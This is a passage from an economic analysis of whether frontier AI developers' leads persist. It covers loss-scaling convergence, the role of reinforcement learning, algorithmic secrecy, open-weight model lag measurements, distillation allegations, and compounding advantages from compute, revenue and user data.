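Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve between estimated loss and scores on MMLU, the older and easier version of the same exam. At first, both developers' models are near the bottom of the curve and score about equally badly. Then the better-funded model climbs the steep part while the other is still at the bottom, and a small difference in loss becomes a large difference in score. Eventually both reach the top. The gap rises and falls as before, but a comparison made during the steep part will show a large one.

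The leader's advantage grows with the length of the task. If every step must succeed and failures are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability q completes a task of p steps with probability q^p. Two models that succeed on 99% and 98% of steps are almost indistinguishable on a single question, but on a 100-step task the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. Gundlach and colleagues find that the more steps a task needs, the longer the better-funded developer stays ahead. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, though a stronger model may also be better at fixing them.

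Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. If the observer accepts a 5% risk of error, the expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. They emphasise that this number rises as the gap shrinks, but it is still only 13 tokens at the widest gap in the earlier table and 30 in year 10, which is a sentence or two. People are far worse judges than an ideal observer who can see every probability, so they may well find the two models equally good. Still, the calculation shows that a gap of 0.09 is a real difference in what the models have learned.

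The convergence argument is even harder to defend for contests. A runner who is 1% faster than a rival may win nearly every race and take the full prize each time. Gundlach and colleagues accept that in competitive games a player with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away, citing Andy Jones's work on board games. They add that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play. Board games have a perfect strategy, but it is much less clear that cyberattack and defence, trading or litigation do. In such settings the outcome depends on whose model is better, and the developer with a fixed budget never has the better model.

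So the convergence argument works best for tasks with a ceiling, such as the clinic's letter summaries. At some loss the summaries are good enough, and cheap models will reach that loss whatever the leaders do next. The bank can't rely on this, because defending its network has no such ceiling.

### Reinforcement learning and the loss curves of 2026

The scaling law covers *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs and training strengthens whatever led to success. Gundlach and colleagues say models converge because they all approach the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. RL has no such target, and they say they are uncertain whether their conclusions apply to RL.

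Much better evidence on this arrived in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling law, replied in December with Anthropic's own curve (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He notes that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on RL.

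Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models illustrates this. A Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists each model's approximate loss and its score on an index that Anthropic built from many capability tests. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not on the same scale as the figures above.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
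| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, though their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses, but cautions that the index results come from different test configurations.

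For about three years, pretraining loss was a poor guide to OpenAI's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses and concludes that almost all of the company's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A developer could have matched OpenAI's loss throughout that time while its models fell steadily behind in capability. This counts against inferring equal capability from converging loss. The view that the biggest pretraining run wins also has a problem, since o3 beat a model with better pretraining.

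The gains from RL also seem to depend on which tasks developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which gave models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not focused on that kind of setting. A business may therefore see a much larger gap between models if its work resembles what the leading developers train on.

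Gains from pretraining then picked up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. This does not by itself contradict diminishing returns to compute, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without such a chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

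The available figures suggest that small differences in loss can matter a lot for capability. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76, only 0.15 lower, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki also warned that nobody knows how low loss can go and that small improvements near the floor could bring very large gains in intelligence, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. If that is right, the shrinking loss gap in the *Meek Models* calculation does not imply a shrinking gap in capability.

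The unknown floor also makes it hard to say how much compute a given improvement takes. If the floor is 0.50, cutting the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 lowers the reducible loss from 0.30 to 0.26, which takes 2.5 times the compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same cut lowers the reducible loss from 0.15 to 0.11, which takes more than seven times the compute. Both figures borrow the exponent of 0.155 only for illustration.

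### Who owns the algorithms?

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This figure covers RL as well as pretraining, according to a clarification cited in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there points out that the very strongest models could have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

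If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 615,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five days. A university group with 100 H100s would need about 80 years. A run of this size is therefore a small job for a leading developer but infeasible for an ordinary laboratory. It might be feasible for a mid-sized company if it knew how to use the compute as well as Anthropic does.

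Much depends on that proviso. Gundlach and colleagues assume that both developers get the same 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms. This is reasonable for published ideas such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but less so for methods that a company keeps to itself. Their equation is easy to rerun with other assumptions.

| When the fixed-budget developer gets new algorithms | Widest gap in loss | Gap in year 10 |
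|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.20 (year 3.3) | 0.09 |
| One year late | 0.28 (year 2.5) | 0.11 |
| Never | 0.55 (year 5.8) | 0.49 |

A one-year delay in sharing algorithmic advances does little lasting damage, because it only multiplies the fixed-budget developer's reducible loss by 1.17. If the advances stay secret permanently, the gap peaks nearly three times as high and has hardly narrowed by year 10. Faster algorithmic progress increases the difference between sharing and secrecy. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains in efficiency. If both developers got these gains at once, the gap would peak at only 0.12, after two years, but if the fixed-budget developer never got them, it would peak at 0.62.

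Algorithmic advances are unlikely to stay secret permanently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that such advances can leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers. Open-weight models trail the leaders by months rather than decades, so the middle row is probably the most accurate for well-funded followers.

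Even a published algorithm may not help everyone equally. Many improvements are *scale-dependent*, meaning they save more compute in larger training runs. Davidson gives a made-up example in which *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. In this example, a small developer who reads the paper on the day it appears gains about a tenth of a doubling, while a large one gains two doublings. With algorithms like these, the result lies somewhere between the top and bottom rows of the table even if no developer keeps its algorithms secret.

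Compute also helps developers find the algorithms, because researchers need chips to test which ideas work. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the progress. The exponents are assumptions, but Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, the claim that algorithms matter more than compute is partly a result of how the gains are counted, because developers used some of the compute to find the algorithms.

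Someone who rents a model benefits from every secret algorithm that went into it without having to know any of them, just as a passenger benefits from an airline's maintenance procedures. But secrecy takes away the alternative supplier, and with it much of the user's bargaining power over price and terms.

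## How far behind the leaders are freely available models?

For most users, the alternative to renting a leading developer's model is an open-weight model, which they can keep even if its developer raises prices or shuts down the service. *Closed* models stay on their owners' servers. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about as capable as the best closed model from three months earlier. Other 2026 estimates of the gap range from two to eight months, mostly because the testers chose different tests.

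### How to measure a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a closed model on public sale scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

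The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If each new open-weight leader arrives 64 days behind and remains the best for 100 days, people who rely on these models are 64 to 164 days behind, and 114 on average. A figure for release day is therefore the smallest lag they face. The lag also depends on what counts as release. Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so anyone content to use Moonshot's own service was only 52 days behind.

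This method measures the lag only at levels that open-weight models have already reached, so K3.1 Pro's lag at release would still have been 64 days even if Anthropic had doubled its score in October. The method also leaves out models that developers keep in-house, which make the true lag longer.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI (2026) runs its own general index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its results on narrower skills. Two government bodies also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports its results in CAISI (2026) and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

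| Tester | Capability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
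| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | Leading models | about 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Leading models | 4.4 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results and included two that are not public, so developers could not easily train for them. On three maths competitions, V4 scored 96–97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, both so close to the maximum that the tests could show little difference between them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

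CAISI combines the tests with a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, a large difference for anyone who has to check and repair the failures.

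The pattern was the same for GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. CAISI's results also call for some caution, because CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China and outsiders cannot rerun a private test. But AISI's short cybersecurity tasks and CAISI's tests showed the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2.

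AISI also ran simulated attacks on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence, but a larger lag on long tasks fits the earlier calculation about 100-step tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes the lag as a sign that open-weight models, though strong on the surface, sometimes generalise less well.

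How far freely available models lag behind the leaders depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 placed first in a web page-building contest that developers judged blind, but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

Even on a fixed set of tests, the measured lag for a single model can be erratic, because the best closed models improve in steps. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. Two weeks later Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, which put it between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a model five months old. A difference of less than two points can therefore change the measured lag by as much as three months. Each score's margin of error is larger than that difference, so averages over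 many models are safer.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index. The line reached zero on 3 December, the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start. The same analysis on 18 benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but had grown moderately on most of the other tests.

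The gap to the leaders on the Intelligence Index can change quickly. In October K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader, according to Willison. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by 4 December. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

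The other series give conflicting results. Epoch AI's general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI's cybersecurity lag fell from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Raschka's figures at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

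Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against plotting a single trend line, because developers master each set of benchmarks and then move on. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading developer jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. They find that open-weight models have caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time they took in the previous one.

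That is compatible with a flat lag. The first closed model of an era is usually its weakest, and its developer has moved on to newer models by the time anyone matches it. Three eras also give only two ratios, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models was subjective. Mozilla's figures can be extrapolated in a similar way. The task length that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's line looked just as convincing in June.

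Freely available models have probably stayed roughly three to six months behind the leaders overall since 2024, while their lag in coding has shrunk. If the leaders start improving faster, though, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in capability. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap was around 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026.

### Why followers catch up without overtaking

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why a lag can persist while everyone improves. Better chips and algorithms make any given level of performance cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a given level (the *access effect*), and developers with any budget, including the largest, can reach a higher level for the same money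 (the *performance effect*). Pilz and colleagues adapted both effects from an earlier argument about data.

Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year, three developers have fixed budgets, and capability X initially costs $1 billion. The last three columns show each developer's effective compute as a multiple of what X requires.

| Year | Cost of X | $1 billion budget | $100 million budget | $1 million budget |
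|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1.3 | $100 million | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3.9 | $1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

All three eventually get X, but whenever a smaller developer reaches it, the largest is far beyond it. If R is the ratio of two budgets and g the yearly gain in efficiency, the smaller developer is behind by

L = ln R / ln g

years. Nothing in the formula makes L shrink over time. It grows if the leader keeps raising its budget, as in the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, and loses its importance if the task has a ceiling.

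Rearranged, the formula converts a lag of L years into a compute ratio, R = g^L. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 and a six-month lag to a factor of 2.4. A developer who matches a model six months late can therefore do so with about 40% of the original compute, purely because methods and chips have improved. With tenfold yearly gains, the factors would be 1.8 and 3.2.

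The real differences in compute are much larger than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, 148.2 against 150.0. Sixfold yearly gains in efficiency would have let Moonshot use 2.3 times less compute than GPT-5 took. It apparently used 11 times less, so something else accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

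### Distillation

One candidate is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce the ones that remain. If the answers include their reasoning, the weaker model can learn to imitate that too.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, using proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

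China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The agencies accept that the technique is legitimate in research, but object to unauthorised access and breaches of the American companies' terms.

It is harder to establish how much of the catch-up is due to distillation. The alleged volume is large enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The compute savings vary widely by subject. The smaller Qwen models into which DeepSeek distilled R1 needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on a science exam, and several orders of magnitude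 less on a maths test. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it.

That guess could roughly account for Kimi K2.5's missing factor of five, but it does not prove that distillation was the cause. Moonshot could have saved some compute with its own ideas, or by reconstructing other developers' methods from public information. Distillation also has limits. Very small models learn much less from it. On the same science exam, R1 scored 71.5%, its 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%. Developers still need their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many settings, so calling distillation the core of six companies' strategies probably overstates its role.

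Distillation may also leave gaps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which Kimi K3 tried to exploit 41 flaws in a web browser's code. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If closed models refuse to write exploits, developers who train on their outputs get few examples to learn from. For K3.1 Pro, part of any lag may also be by choice, since *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights.

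Distillation does little to help a developer overtake the leaders, because nobody can copy a model's answers until its owner makes it available. If a leader stopped selling its best model, everyone else would fall further behind.

### When a few months matter

Suppose a capability brings a steady benefit for D months after it first appears. A user who gets it L months late misses a fraction L/D of the benefit, or all of it if L is greater than D. With a four-month lag, a clinic that summarises letters for ten years misses about 3% of the benefit, while a trader who wants to exploit a pricing error that lasts a week misses all of it.

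Most everyday work resembles the clinic's. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian compares using frontier models for such work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but AISI's cost figures support his point. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

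Hardware adds to the lag for anyone who wants to run the model on their own computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, so most people will have to pay a hosting company to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so a student using a home computer may be closer to twelve months behind than three.

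In cybersecurity, a longer lag can be good for users. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. Each extra month gives a bank with that access a longer head start, which a bank with only open-weight models doesn't get.

The preparation time is short and uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios treated the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink. But British and American tests of K3 the following week found a wide gap in those capabilities. Even so, K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

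The lag hardly matters for some attacks, because open-weight models are already good enough to carry them out. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Defence against such attacks depends on how quickly a published fix ships. A better model also helps defenders less where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of toxicology, where even a very capable model may not find cures for poisons that a weaker one helped design.

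Contests such as trading, where a small edge can win the whole prize, are harsher still. So is research, because credit for a discovery tends to go to whoever publishes first. If a closed model can prove a theorem in September and an open-weight model can't until December, someone else will probably publish the proof before a mathematician who has only the open-weight model. That mathematician can still work on problems that nobody with the better model has tried.

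## Do the leaders' advantages compound?

Freely available models have stayed roughly three to six months behind the leaders since 2024, but the lag would grow if being ahead helped a developer pull further ahead. This could happen because more customers lower the cost per customer, revenue pays for more compute, users supply training data, and a strong model can help build the next one. These feedback loops widen a lead only if the developer in front gains proportionally more from them than the developers behind. In the longer run, AI might also replace the work that lets people without wealth earn it.

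### Spreading the cost of training

Developers pay for training once, however many people go on to use the model, and each answer then costs little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this a classic example of economies of scale. If training costs F, serving each customer costs c, and there are N customers, the average cost per customer is

F/N + c.

If F is $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The same model can serve many trades, so N can be very large.

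*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) argues that a supplier will train a model if m·U ≥ F, where F is the fixed cost of training, m is the price minus the running cost per unit of use, and U is the use the supplier expects over the model's lifetime, discounted to the present. By the same reasoning, if all customers together provide a margin M, the market has room for at most about M/F developers.

Suppose the margin M is $30 billion and the training cost F is $5 billion, which leaves room for six developers. If training costs triple every year and the margin only doubles, there is room for only two developers after two years. If both triple, there is still room for six. So this loop concentrates the market only if training costs grow faster than the margin. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems grew about threefold a year over 15 years, and they say it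 is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. Revenue has also grown quickly of late. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

A growing market may still not make room for more developers, because developers choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton found that in industries where firms compete through advertising or research, a larger market can lead existing firms to spend more instead of drawing in new ones. Leaders can also benefit in two other ways. Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that when one performer can serve everybody at little extra cost, a small edge in quality can bring an enormous share of the income. Brian Arthur showed that under increasing returns, early accidents can decide which of several similar technologies wins, even if it is not the best.

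However, a low average cost gives the leader money to reinvest only if its price exceeds its running costs. Korinek and Vipra noted in late 2024 that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely exceeded those costs. If so, investors were paying for the next model, and they can also pay for a newcomer's model. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had the third-ranked model within 17 months.

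Customers may keep much of the benefit of scale. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that a 1% higher training cost is associated with a price only 0.43% higher. At that rate, a model that cost twice as much to train sells for about 35% more. Models that cost more to train also tend to be better, which would raise their price anyway, so the figure doesn't isolate how much of the training cost developers pass on.

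### Turning revenue into compute

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes another loop, in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. Whether this widens a lead depends on how fast revenue rises with compute. Suppose each developer spends all its revenue on next year's compute, and revenue is proportional to compute to the power β. A developer with ρ times its rival's compute this year will then have ρ^β times as much next year.

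With β at 1.2, a fourfold lead grows to 5.3-fold after one year and 7.4-fold after two. With β at 0.8, it shrinks to 3.0-fold and then 2.4-fold. So the loop compounds only if ten times the compute brings in more than ten times the revenue. Nobody seems to have measured β, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies to which the loop should apply best, do not simply show the leader pulling away. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic was catching up in both revenue and funding.

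There is more evidence that compute leads to better models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how much of the difference in MMLU-Pro scores came from training compute, methods shared across the field, each developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, and the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period.

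That result may already be out of date, because the frontier model at the end of the sample was GPT-4.5, which o3 later surpassed despite weaker pretraining. But developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers, so having more money is still an advantage.

Revenue lets the leading developers buy more compute. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks these two buyers are the most likely reason the price of renting AI chips rose about 30%, which makes it harder for smaller developers to keep up.

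Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two developers' compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share of the world's compute after t years is 0.2 × (4/3)^t. The amounts below are multiples of the world's total compute at the start.

| Year | World | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 47% |
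| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 38.2 | 84% |

Everyone else's share falls from 80% to 16%, but they still have 48 times as much compute as at the start. Competing with the leaders becomes much harder for them, but a clinic that only needs enough compute to run a model is much better off.

The leaders' share would pass 100% after 5.6 years, so by then their growth has to slow to the rate of chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and used up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would require spending to more than double each year, even with better chips. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output, though investors could lose patience much sooner.

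### Learning from users

Data from customers can also improve a product and so attract more customers. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of learning. In *across-user learning*, one customer's data improves the product for everybody, as drivers' data improves the traffic predictions in Google Maps. In *within-user learning*, the product adapts to a single customer, as a smart thermostat does. A chatbot uses within-user learning when it remembers a person's projects, and across-user learning when its developer retrains the model on millions of conversations.

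Across-user learning can compound a leader's advantage. In the simplest version of Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm that wins the customers in one period increases its advantage and wins them in every later period. Within-user learning gives existing customers a reason to stay but doesn't attract new ones.

However, the firm with the most data doesn't have to win. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth $14 a year to each customer and cannot improve further. A newcomer's product is worth $10, but a year of customer data would raise it to $16. The newcomer has to sell at $4 below cost in the first year and can then earn $2 a year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, those later profits are worth $18 today, so the loss is worth taking. To keep the newcomer out, the incumbent would have to sell at a loss of $14 every year. The newcomer can succeed this way only if it learns more from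 data than the incumbent does and has investors willing to cover the first-year loss.

Whether the leaders' advantages compound therefore depends heavily on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated these returns from the internal logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Each doubling of the number of past searches raised the share of searches that led to a click by the same number of percentage points. They predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's share from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it requires strong assumptions.

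*How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* reports a larger benefit from data. In an experiment that kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data, more data improved the results for rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic studied. The two findings are compatible, since on a logarithmic curve the same amount of extra data helps a small search engine much more than it helps Bing. User data may therefore be a serious barrier for a start-up but a minor one between large rivals.

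The best-documented case in AI is Meta's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each public release, Meta filtered a sample of conversations, had annotators compare and rewrite the replies, trained a second model to predict which replies people would prefer, and used that model to train the next chatbot. In week-long controlled tests, seven of eight releases increased engagement, and engagement depth rose by up to 19.4%.

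That is a working data loop, but it depended less on users' behaviour than the results might suggest. The main training signal came from the annotators, whom any well-funded developer can hire. Only two of the behavioural signals Meta tried were reliable enough to help select training data: whether the user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up. More engaging conversation also doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

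User data can also help a challenger. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model on live interactions with programmers and can produce a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that in a controlled test of this method, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor built on Moonshot's open-weight models, yet *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that its Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, close to the 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. A company's own benchmark is weak evidence, though it is built around its customers' work. The same article reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, so a leading developer may end up owning even a successful challenger.

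Hagiu and Wright also point out that customer data can lose its value. Their example in *Is knowledge power?* is speech-recognition software, which used to improve as it learned a particular person's voice. Then public data sets and better algorithms allowed many companies to offer programs that worked for nearly anyone. For language models, Korinek and Vipra did not consider user data the main source of improvement in 2024.
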